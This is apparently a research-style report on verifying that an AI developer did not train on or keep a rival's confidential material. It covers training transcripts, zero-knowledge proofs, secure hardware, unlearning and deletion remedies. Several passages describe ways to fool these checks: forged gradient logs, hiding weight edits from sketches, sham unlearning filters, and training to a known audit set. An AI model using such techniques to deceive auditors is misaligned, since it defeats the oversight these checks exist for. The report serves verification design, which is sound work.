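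An honest company may have good reasons to withhold some records, such as a duty to protect another company's secrets. The agreement could let the expert read those records with that company's consent, or have a second expert check that they are irrelevant. If B withholds any other record, the agreement could require the expert to tell A what kind of record it was and allow an arbitrator to assume that it would have hurt B's case, so that B would gain much less by hiding a damaging record.

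## Training records, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A neutral expert who arrives after a dispute has begun depends on whatever records B kept. B could instead record its training as it happens, in a form that B can't secretly change later and that someone else can check without reading the whole record. Researchers have been building tools for this since about 2021. These tools can provide good evidence about B's data and starting weights, but much less about where B's researchers got an idea.

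### Why finished weights can't prove non-use

Some of the tests described earlier can use B's finished model to show that B trained on A's text or started from A's weights. No test of the weights alone can prove that B did not, because different training data can lead to the same weights.

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the software takes a small batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, meaning how the model's error on that example would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights using the average:

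new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient

For a single weight, a batch of two examples with gradients of 3 and 5 therefore has the same effect as one with gradients of 1 and 7. In a real model, a substitute batch would have to match on every weight at once, which is far harder. But the match need not be exact, because anyone checking the calculation has to tolerate small errors.

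In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) forged training logs by replacing the examples in a log with others that produced almost the same updates, leaving the recorded weights unchanged. They were studying unlearning, in which a company removes the influence of someone's data from a trained model. With a forged log, the company could claim to have retrained without the data when it had not retrained at all. They concluded that an auditor has to examine the process that produced a model, because the auditor can't tell from the weights whether the data was removed.

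A careful auditor can probably detect existing forgeries. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this noise in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that forged batches often left errors several orders of magnitude larger. For simple networks, infinitely many batches may give exactly the right gradient, but many would contain impossible examples, such as images with pixels brighter than the maximum. The researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that finding a valid substitute is computationally infeasible. A step-by-step record is therefore much better evidence than finished weights, provided the auditor sets the tolerance close to the hardware noise.

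### Commitments

B first needs a way to commit to the contents of a file without revealing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a good modern function. B can publish the hash today, keep the file secret, and reveal the file later to anyone who needs to check it.

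A published value of this kind is a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties it needs. It must reveal nothing about the file, and B must be unable to substitute a different file when it later opens the commitment. A plain hash fails the first requirement when the secret is easy to guess. If B published the hash of its learning rate, A could hash every plausible learning rate until one matched. B therefore hashes the secret together with a long random number, which it reveals only when it opens the commitment.

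For a large dataset, B can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until one hash remains. B can later prove that one document out of a billion was in the dataset by revealing that document and about 30 other hashes, while keeping the rest of the documents secret.

Commitments are easy to make, and B could benefit from them without any of the more elaborate methods below. The day before A delivers its weights, B could commit to its own training code, notes and experiment logs, and deposit the value with a third party. If A later accused B of copying a technique that B already used, B could open the file that describes it. A dishonest company might commit to a hundred recipes and open whichever one suited it, so the third party should record how many commitments B makes. A commitment shows only that a file existed by a certain date, and the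 file's contents could still be false.

### Early training transcripts

B needs a training transcript to connect its files to an actual model. The transcript is a step-by-step record of the data, settings and intermediate weights. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed using one as evidence and called the method proof-of-learning. As Thudi and colleagues describe the method, a verifier picks a step, loads the weights recorded just before it, and repeats the step with the recorded batch and settings. If the result is close enough to the next recorded weights, the step is plausible.

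Jia and colleagues wanted to help a model's true owner prove that it had trained the model. A thief with only the finished weights would find it very hard to invent a plausible transcript leading up to them. B would have a much easier task, because it has the real transcript and would need to forge only the steps that used A's documents. The transcript would also be difficult to store. For a model as large as the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, a transcript with 1,000 copies of the weights would need nearly two petabytes.

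In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check called proof-of-training-data, which takes less computation. Like the training-order test, it relies on models assigning higher probability to text they were just trained on, so the verifier looks for this effect in each saved copy of the weights. A would be worried about undeclared data, but according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the method often misses it because a model can memorise some undeclared text as well as all the declared text.

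### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, published in September 2026, is the most practical of these methods so far. They designed it to make research claims easier to verify, but it could also help in a dispute like the one between A and B. A program on the trainer's machines, called the prover, writes the record, and a verifier checks it. The trainer may be dishonest. Here B would be the trainer and the neutral expert the verifier.

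At each training step:

1. The prover records short fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimizer state (running averages of recent gradients and other values that the training software keeps between steps).
2. The trainer performs the update, and the prover records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The prover calculates a random-looking number from these fingerprints, which decides whether to check the step.
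4. If the step is selected, the prover repeats it from the same starting point using the declared training program, and compares the results.
5. The prover signs the record and links it to the one before, so that later changes would break the chain.

B has to supply the fingerprints before it learns whether the prover will check the step, so it can't cheat only on unchecked steps. It also can't keep restarting until the checks happen to miss its cheating, because the verifier registers each run in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

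If the prover checks a fraction p of the steps and k of the steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of steps were checked, the prover would catch at least one false step 63% of the time when there were 100 of them, and more than 99% of the time when there were 500. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the prover caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to corrupt a model's behaviour.

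Those experiments spread the changes evenly across training, but a recipient could concentrate them in a few steps. Large language models often train on millions of tokens per step, so B could fit a fifty-page confidential document into a single false step. The chance of catching it would be 1%, or about 5% if B repeated the document in five steps. To catch a single false step 95% of the time, the prover would have to check 95% of all steps, which would nearly double the work of training. Random checks are therefore much better at detecting large-scale use of a competitor's outputs than the use of one short, valuable document.

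### What the weight sketch adds

Storing the full weights at every step would bring back the storage problem of proof-of-learning. Liu and Sharma's prover instead multiplies each weight matrix W by a narrow matrix Q made from random numbers, and records a hash of the result:

sketch = W × Q

If W has 4,000 columns, Q might have only 40. The sketch links the end of each step to the start of the next, so B can't substitute other weights in between. It also lets the verifier confirm that the finished model belongs to the record.

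Small edits always change the sketch, because with 40 columns in Q, B would have to change at least 41 weights in a row of W to keep that row's sketch the same. Whenever the prover repeats a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight, which is more likely to be an altered one if B has altered many.

Liu and Sharma nonetheless prove a weaker guarantee than the simple formula gives. If B trains on a hidden document in the ordinary way, the optimizer state also changes, and a check will catch this because it compares the whole state. But B could edit the weights directly, hide the edit from the sketch, and leave the optimizer state as it would have been without the edit. With the 40-column sketch, such an edit might change only about 1% of the weights, so comparing one random weight would miss it 99% of the time. After 500 false steps, the guaranteed chance of detection would be only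 about 5%.

It is uncertain whether anyone could make a useful edit of this kind. Liu and Sharma, the system's inventors, tried on a model with 100 million parameters, and the sketch detected all their attempts. A company with a lot of money at stake might try harder than they did.

### Checking whether a document was included

The prover also fingerprints every stretch of tokens of a chosen length in the training data. To check whether B used one of A's documents, the verifier fingerprints the document the same way and looks for matches. If there are none, and the record passes all the other checks, the verifier can conclude that the declared training probably didn't use that wording. This evidence is valuable to B because a membership inference test on a finished model can't provide it.

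The search detects only matching wording, so if B's staff had rewritten A's test problems before training on them, almost none of the fingerprints would match. The same search works for any other text, so anyone who holds the record can find out which public datasets B used. Liu and Sharma's public website already displays this information for the runs that researchers submit. B would therefore want to show its record to the expert but not to A.

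Besides the record, the expert would need the complete initial state of the training run and the finished weights, but not the training program. If B began with weights already trained on A's material, the record of the later training might contain no sign of it. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier would notice such a problem by inspecting the initial state. A safer rule would require B to generate random starting weights from a number that the expert chose.

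The system also relies on B being unable to copy or alter a small, deliberately obscured part of the prover, even though that part runs on B's machines. Liu and Sharma describe some of their protections against tampering as "best-effort". Their mathematical proof assumes a stronger, slower cryptographic method in place of the obscured part.

The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, trained on two chips, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The base model for MAI-Thinking-1 has nearly 500 times as many parameters as that model, and nobody has shown that the overhead would stay this low at that size. If it did, a $100 million training run would cost up to $19 million more, a large expense given that B may never need the evidence.

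### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The expert in the last example has to see B's weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove this requirement, because it shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

A common illustration involves a colour-blind man who holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. A woman who can see the colours tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

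*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a party correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. B's software would express the training as a very large set of equations, commit to the values in them, and answer random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. In the system described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer swaps in a forbidden training example or skips an update. The verifier learns that B followed the agreed rules but doesn't see the examples or the gradients.

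*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a faster method that links a model to an approved dataset without proving each training step. This could show that B used the approved data, but B would need a proof that accounts for every training update to show that it used nothing else.

Such proofs still require a great deal of computation. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it described as the first such proof for deep learning, and most work since then has involved small models or partial training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) surveys the overhead and reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This is partly because AI chips are fast at low-precision arithmetic, while the proofs require exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. The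 software also has to account for every intermediate value. For one such step on a 7-billion-parameter model, it allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time. Checking a finished proof usually takes milliseconds to seconds.

| What the proof shows | Model | Cost of producing it |
|---|---|---|
| One training step was correct | VGG-11, an older image classifier | About 15 minutes |
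| One low-rank fine-tuning step was correct | 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes |
| A finished model's score on a 512-token text | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds for the main operations |
| A finished model's score on a 512-token text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Randomly chosen steps of a full training run were correct | 405 billion parameters (a design, not yet built) | An estimated 2–10% of the training cost, plus less than 1% for the proofs |

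The figures for finished models come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), published in October. Its method needs much less computation because it doesn't prove how the model was trained. B commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and B proves the committed model's loss on that text.

A could combine this with the canaries described earlier. After B committed to its weights, A would reveal the random string it had planted in its document and 999 alternatives, and B would prove its model's loss on each. At 131 seconds per string, the proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 36 hours on one chip. A would get a valid p-value without seeing B's weights, and B couldn't falsify the losses. However, B would have to disclose its model's architecture, and somebody would have to confirm that the committed weights belonged to the model B sells.

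### Proofs for leading models

Xia and colleagues report that proving fine-tuning multiplies its cost a thousandfold. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion to complete and prove. An earlier estimate for full training was higher, at about 500,000 times the original computation. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such costs result from trying to prove everything, and propose checking random parts of the run instead.

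Under this design, B would commit to its training recipe, dataset and starting weights before training began. Devices on the network would record fingerprints of the data passing between B's machines, so that B couldn't later invent a run. During training, B would also commit to six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. When an auditor selected a step, B would repeat the calculation and prove that randomly chosen entries agreed with its commitments. By the same formula as before, if at least 1% of the entries are wrong, 4,605 random checks will miss them all at most about once in 10²⁰ tries.

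This design is promising for A and B because it would keep the recipe secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, since the verifier has to know which calculation to check. Such proofs would be useless to a company whose procedure is its most valuable secret. Peigné and colleagues propose publishing only a commitment to the recipe and a general program for checking proofs. B could also prove selected facts about its recipe, such as that it had no reinforcement learning stage or used no more than a set amount of computation.

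The researchers think a working version could exist in about 36 months. They estimate that it would raise the cost of a $100 million training run by $2 million to $10 million, mostly because the chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order to make the results repeatable. But they have not measured the complete system, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of a training step that calculates the gradients. They say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

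The initial design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread across several data centres. Many leading models now use at least one of these, so 36 months may be optimistic for the models companies are most likely to fight over.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more cautious design that also uses network devices and random samples, but would have isolated computers repeat the selected calculations. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup, in case they mature enough to become the better choice.

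### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

A mathematically sound proof can still mislead people about how a model behaves. Luck and colleagues showed this in July 2026 with systems that certify a hidden model's accuracy or fairness. They knew the auditor's test data in advance and constructed training data to suit it. The resulting model scored over 99% on the test data but below 30% on new data of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked correctly and the researchers did not interfere with the training procedure.

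Six of the nine published certification systems examined were at least partly vulnerable. The procedures for some of the six were not fully specified, but they appeared to rely on public test data. The remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor chooses fresh test data, as Liang and colleagues' method requires. The auditor also can't safely reuse the data once the developer has seen it.

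In a dispute over restricted text, B could exploit the same weakness if it knew which passages A planned to search for. It could paraphrase those and train on the others word for word. A should therefore keep its list secret until B has committed to its model and its training record.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a much faster way to keep secrets apart. It is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read what is inside. Before sending it anything secret, an outsider can ask for remote attestation, in which the processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the hash matches a program the outsider has already inspected, the outsider can send its data encrypted so that only that program can read it.

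*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses secure hardware to run an evaluator's tests on a developer's weights without showing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. Both sides first inspect the test program and agree on what it may output. After each side checks the attestation, the developer loads its weights and the evaluator loads its questions. The program runs the test inside the protected environment and releases a signed result. The paper describes a prototype tested on Meta's Llama 3.1.

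An arrangement like this could have reduced the trouble over FrontierMath. Epoch AI could have tested o3 on new problems without showing them to OpenAI, and OpenAI could have kept its weights secret. The same equipment could run the sealed lineage test that A and B considered earlier, because attestation would show each company that the computer was running the agreed program. The companies would still have to check that B had loaded the right model.

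Many large models don't fit in the memory of one protected environment. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the protected environment only for the client's text and the steps that need no weights, and leaves the heavy multiplication to ordinary chips. To hide the text, the protected program adds random numbers to the data before sending it out. For example, to multiply a secret 7 by the provider's secret weight of 3, the program adds 5 and sends 12. The outside chip returns 36, and the program subtracts 15 to get 21. A preparation stage lets the program calculate the amount to subtract without revealing the weights to it. In the paper's tests, attackers could reconstruct 1.34% of the tokens on average, compared with over 97.5% without the protection. The method assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if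 they try to learn what they can from it.

Protected environments can also help check training records. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. The provider commits to the values at the edges of every block. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a protected environment repeats their calculations and reports whether the results match. If B used this method for its own training, the expert could check the record without holding B's weights. Because the comparison allows for rounding, it would also need the tight tolerance that Suliman and colleagues recommend.

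The main weakness of secure hardware is that the suspected company may own the building that houses it. Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, side-channel attacks and supply-chain tampering from their security claims. A side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. In a physical attack, someone with access to the machine might connect equipment between the processor and its memory chips to record or alter the signals passing between them.

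Researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail, in October 2025. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, including keys used for attestation. With an attestation key, B could run a different program while signing a report that the agreed one was running. B could then read A's secrets and invent the test result. Physical attacks are unlikely when both companies use a computer in a guarded, neutral building, but they are a serious risk when B keeps the computer in its own data centre.

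### Undeclared runs and rewritten ideas

Even a flawless proof covers only the training run that B declared. B could train another model on A's documents elsewhere, learn which settings worked best, and then use those settings in the declared run. That run would pass every check because it would be fully recorded and its data would not include A's documents.

Network devices can help only if they are connected to the machines B used. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal on LessWrong, does not cover data centres unknown to the verifier and states that it would need a reliable way to track chips. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes verifying that a data centre isn't training a leading model, without revealing confidential information about its work. This might rule out a large secret run in a data centre the verifier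 knows about, but B's researchers could still learn a lot from experiments far too small to count as training a leading model. An expert could also compare B's total computing use with its declared runs, though small experiments might be hard to notice there too.

Copied ideas are even harder to rule out. Suppose one of B's hosting engineers remembers how A selects its web pages and describes the method to a colleague in the research group, who then writes new code to do the same, using only B's data and B's random starting weights. Every entry in the training record is true, no document of A's appears in it, and a zero-knowledge proof correctly confirms that B followed its committed recipe, but neither the record nor the proof can show who thought of the recipe.

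## Returning, deleting and retraining after access ends

When B's hosting contract with A ends, B no longer has a reason to keep A's material. Confidentiality agreements usually include a return-or-destroy clause, which requires the recipient to return or delete what it received, and often to certify in writing that it has done so. The clause is harder to apply to AI than to physical drawings, because A's documents may have influenced a model that B considers its own.

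### What the clause has to reach

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li describes a fairly thorough clause for employees. Anyone who leaves xAI must return all confidential material, give the company a usable copy of anything stored on personal systems, and then permanently delete it from those systems. They must also hand over passwords and let xAI check that the deletion took place.

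The clause extends to any other material "containing or disclosing" confidential information. That plainly includes a copied file, but lawyers could dispute whether a model trained on the file contains it. A's contract with B should therefore name trained models and their outputs.

| Material | Why deletion may miss it | What the contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | Staff keep notes, chats and copies in personal accounts | A written list of every place where B stored A's material |
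| Backups | B can't easily remove one file from a backup of a whole system | A date by which B overwrites them, and a ban on restoring the files before then |
| Checkpoints | B may keep hundreds of intermediate versions of a model | Deletion of every version saved after training first used the secret |
| Models trained with the secret | B regards them as its own property | Deletion or retraining, including of later models built from them |
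| Data those models produced | It looks like ordinary training data | Records of which model produced each file |

If B encrypts A's files with a separate key from the start, it can later make every copy, including backups, unreadable by destroying the key. Generated data is harder to deal with. Suppose B trains a small model on A's grading instructions and uses it to score ten million web pages. Deleting the small model doesn't delete the scores, and B's next large model will learn from the pages that scored well.

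### The exit certificate in xAI v. Li

xAI alleges that Li copied its files on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate saying that he had searched diligently for xAI's documents and returned them all. On 11 August, xAI found the copying during a routine review of security logs. According to the complaint, Li then admitted taking the files and covering his tracks, both in meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement.

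The certificate gave xAI two extra claims against Li, one for breaking the certificate and one for fraud, and would make it hard for him to say he didn't know the rules. It was very weak evidence of deletion, since a person willing to steal files will probably also sign a false statement. It may have done harm, because xAI says it relied on it and let Li leave without investigating further. The logs that exposed the copying presumably existed on 1 August, so xAI would have done better to read them before he left.

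Inspection didn't settle the matter either. On 18 August, Li agreed that experts could copy his devices and accounts. xAI says he left out the password to the account that held its files, and that he had changed that password a week earlier, after receiving its demand letter. It also says the experts found traces of other accounts he had not listed. Li's lawyer replied that Li did not remember them. Such a search can prove that material remains, but it can't rule out copies in an account the experts don't know about.

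xAI sued on 28 August. Five days later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) told Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. It also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. The order covered "copies, derivatives, or materials created therefrom", which is wider than the wording of xAI's contract.

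### Deleting without destroying evidence

The same order forbade Li to delete anything related to xAI's information himself. If he had wiped his devices, nobody could have worked out what he took, when he opened it or whether he sent it to anyone. B would be in a similar position if its contract required deletion within 30 days and A had threatened to sue. Deleting the files might unlawfully destroy evidence, but keeping them would break the contract and leave them where B's researchers might find them.

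A sealed deposit solves most of this problem. A neutral examiner makes an exact copy of the relevant storage, including timestamps and traces of deleted files. The examiner records the copy's hash, encrypts it and keeps it outside both companies, then supervises deletion from B's systems. Nobody opens the copy unless a court orders it or both companies agree, and the examiner destroys it when the dispute ends. Similarly, the order against Li allowed a third party to copy his devices and produce a redacted version if he objected that they held private communications with his lawyers.

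B should also deposit any suspect model and a few of its checkpoints with the examiner before deleting them. A hash would prove which file B had, but a lineage test requires the model itself. Five checkpoints of a model the size of MAI-Thinking-1's base would take up less than ten terabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle. The greater risk is that someone could steal the deposited files from the examiner.

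### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had to delete any algorithms derived even partly from Facebook data it had collected illegally. In 2021, the FTC gave Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, 90 days to destroy all models developed "in whole or in part" with users' improperly obtained photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar requirement in 2022 over data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

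Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that one commissioner called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" because the agency had previously let offenders keep algorithms that derived much of their value from improperly obtained data. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) makes the same argument about deterrence. A developer that only has to delete the source files when caught keeps what the model learned from them, so breaking the rules may be cheaper than buying a licence.

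The FTC now seems less willing to use the remedy. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that did not require any deletion. OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014.

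Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, and certified this to the FTC on 7 April. It later told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, Clarifai did not answer when asked how many models there had been or how long it had used them. Security.NL's *Datingapp OkCupid lekte foto's van 3 miljoen gebruikers voor AI-training* reports that the settlement requires OkCupid's owner to file a sworn compliance report within a year and keep records for ten years. These statements are exit certificates with heavier penalties for lying. Neither article mentions an outside inspection, and a sworn report would not reveal a copy of a model on a forgotten server.

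Destroying a model is a much better remedy for stolen data than for a stolen method. If B trained on A's documents, a court can identify the affected models from B's training records. If B used A's method, B's researchers can still train another model the same way after the first is destroyed, and the destruction also eliminates everything B contributed honestly.

*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), which is mainly about copyright, borrows a more suitable remedy from trade secret law. A "head-start" injunction bars use of the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. If B would have needed nine months of experiments to find A's technique, it could not use the model for nine months. This takes away the time B saved, though the two companies' experts will disagree about how long B would have needed. Where an injunction would be disproportionate, the paper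 suggests an ongoing royalty, which might suit a method that B has built into all its models.

### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

If A's documents entered B's training data, B can go back to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them, remove them from the data and repeat the rest of the run. If the first document appeared 80% of the way through the run, B has to repeat only the last 20%.

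The amount of retraining rises quickly with the number of documents if they are scattered through the run. If *n* documents fall at random points, the first appears on average 1/(*n* + 1) of the way through, and B must repeat everything after it. B therefore repeats, on average, half the run for one document, 90% for nine and 99% for 99.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) demonstrated this kind of replay on billion-parameter language models. Replay works only if the developer kept the necessary records from the start. The tests ran on a single chip, and the paper does not claim to have replayed a leading model's original training, which runs on many machines.

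Retraining without the documents removes their direct influence but can leave an indirect one. If B chose its learning rate by checking which version did best on A's secret test problems, the retrained model will benefit from that choice unless B goes back to its earlier settings. B would also have to discard any data the tainted model generated.

### Whether a model can unlearn

Machine unlearning takes much less compute, because B would adjust the finished model instead of repeating its training. One common approach trains the model to give the restricted text a lower probability, while another scrambles the model's internal response to that text.

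Unlearned knowledge often comes back. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn a set of cybersecurity facts. They then fine-tuned it on 80% of those facts and tested it on the other 20%, which they had chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. The fine-tuning could hardly have taught the model those answers, so any recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there. The test was multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%.

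| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on the other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, a standard method | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| The most resistant new method | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With RMU, the model regained about 90% of the accuracy it had lost. RMU had also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65.1% to 52.8%. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the directions in which the model's internal representations vary most, and that fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Their method concentrates on directions in which the representations vary less. With this method, the model regained only about 18% of the lost accuracy and kept its general knowledge almost intact.

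*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers a compatible explanation. In its tests, unlearning barely changed the first two-thirds of the model's layers, so it mainly altered how the model turned its knowledge into answers. B might undo the unlearning by accident, since *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data can restore forgotten content. A model may also infer a forgotten fact from related facts it retains, according to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026).

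Newer methods do better. The best version in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) stayed close to a model that had never seen the data, even after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten material. But many of these tests use facts that researchers had recently added by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that such facts disappear much faster than knowledge from the original training. If B used A's documents in its main training run, the benchmark results probably overstate how well these methods would remove them.

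A would also have to check that B had unlearned anything at all. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built sham deletions for image classifiers. One left the model untouched and added a filter that detected the supposedly deleted images and returned answers typical of images the model had never seen. In three tests that used only the model's answers, this sham passed 97.7% of the time, and another, which changed only the model's final layer, passed 97.0% of the time.

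The researchers' own test compares the internal representations of the original and altered models. It rejected more than 99% of both shams, but also about 5% of genuine deletions of individual images. Neither sham tried to change the representations it compares, so a company that knew about the test might evade it more often. B would also have to let the examiner run both models on equipment that records their internal activity.

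*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven methods of making language models forget material. It scored them on forgetting, remaining ability, evidence of deletion, and whether outsiders could tell that something was missing. None did well on all four. The paper's remedy improves most of the scores, but it has the original model draft each answer and rejects drafts that seem to contain the deleted material. That might satisfy a user who wants a chatbot to stop repeating personal details, but not A, because B would still be running the model it was supposed to delete.

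A could reasonably accept unlearning as a temporary measure while B retrains, particularly if only a few documents were included by mistake. If the misuse was deliberate, A should insist on retraining, with records that an expert can check, because no one can prove from the weights alone that the material is gone. Neither remedy would do much to stop B from using a stolen training method, because B's engineers would still know it.

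### What people remember

Nobody can delete a training recipe from an engineer's memory, so the only practical remedy is to limit the engineer's work for a while. The order against Li limited his work only until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. After that, he could have started at OpenAI with everything he remembered.

Even so, the order led OpenAI to withdraw its job offer. It also left xAI, OpenAI's competitor, largely in control of when he could work. The litigator Sarah Tishler reports that, according to Li's court filings, FBI agents had seized phones and computers from him the day before xAI sued, and that he invoked his right against self-incrimination when xAI asked about his devices and accounts. Protecting himself in the criminal investigation made it harder for xAI to confirm the deletion that would let him work. A neutral examiner with a fixed deadline would have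 been fairer to him and protected xAI's files equally well.

Li had sold about $7 million of xAI shares that summer, according to the complaint, so he could probably afford some time without work, but most engineers couldn't. An AI engineer who spends a year away from the field also loses more than salary, because much of what they know will be out of date by the end of it. An owner that wants such a limit should have to name the project it is worried about, such as reward design for language models, and pay the engineer if no other suitable work is available. Having to pay would discourage owners from asking for longer restrictions than they need.

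## What a disclosure of compliance should contain

Suppose B kept A's secrets away from its researchers and deleted them when the contract ended. If B told A only that "we complied with all our obligations", A would have nothing to check. B might also mean only that nobody copied the weights to another machine, while A wants to know whether anybody used its training recipe. B would do better to make several narrow claims, give the evidence for each, and admit where that evidence is weak.

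### Claims that someone can check

| B's claim | Best evidence | Who should see it | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| We received these files from A and nothing else | Delivery records signed by both companies, with a hash of each file | A and the expert | Conversations, and material that new employees brought with them |
| Only these people and programs had access | Access list, logs and transfer records | Expert sees names; A sees numbers and job titles | Photographs, memory, and logs that B could have altered |
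| These were all our training runs | Register of runs, matched to total computing use | Expert sees the register; A sees rough totals | Small runs, and machines that B did not declare |
| Our model did not start from A's weights | Lineage test, and starting weights generated from the expert's random number | Expert runs the test; the public can see the result | Training on the answers of A's model |
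| A's documents were not in our training data | Training record that the expert can search and spot-check | Expert searches; A sees the answer | Paraphrases, and undeclared runs |
| We did not use A's training methods | Dated experiments, messages and interviews | Expert only; A sees a conclusion | Remembered ideas, and experiments that B knew to avoid |
| We deleted A's material by this date | Deletion records and an examiner's search | A and the expert | Forgotten accounts and backups |
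| These were the only exceptions | Incident reports and a channel for staff to report breaches | Expert sees all of them; A sees those that concern its material | Breaches that nobody noticed or reported |

B can support its claims about weights and files much better than its claim about methods, so it should state the claim about methods less confidently. It should also follow the wording of the contract. For example, "We did not train on A's test problems" leaves open whether B used them to choose between versions of its model, which the contract may also forbid.

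Each claim also needs dates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors list the conditions on which a finding depends and downgrade the finding if any condition changes. If the expert tested B's weights in October and B released a retrained version in November, A would need a new test.

### Matching computing use to declared runs

B could make only true claims about its released model while hiding another model that it had trained on A's documents. An auditor who concluded from those claims that B had complied would be making what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is examining one part of a company and drawing a conclusion about the whole. The risk of this error is the main weakness of any disclosure in which the company under suspicion decides what to declare.

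The best available check is compute accounting. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, an inspector establishes how much computing a company's machines did and how much of it the declared work accounts for. If almost nothing is left over, the company can't have done a large undeclared run on those machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for every job in a data centre. Together, the receipts would prove that none of the jobs belonged to a forbidden run and that the jobs used the centre's whole capacity, without revealing the work.

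Suppose B has 10,000 processors and trained its model in June. Over 30 days, the processors could have worked for

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million hours

B's logs account for 6.9 million hours: 2.0 million for the main training run, 1.2 million for smaller experiments and 3.7 million for serving customers. The other 300,000 hours, about 4%, are missing. There could easily be an innocent explanation, such as processors that were idle or under repair, or jobs that crashed before the software logged them.

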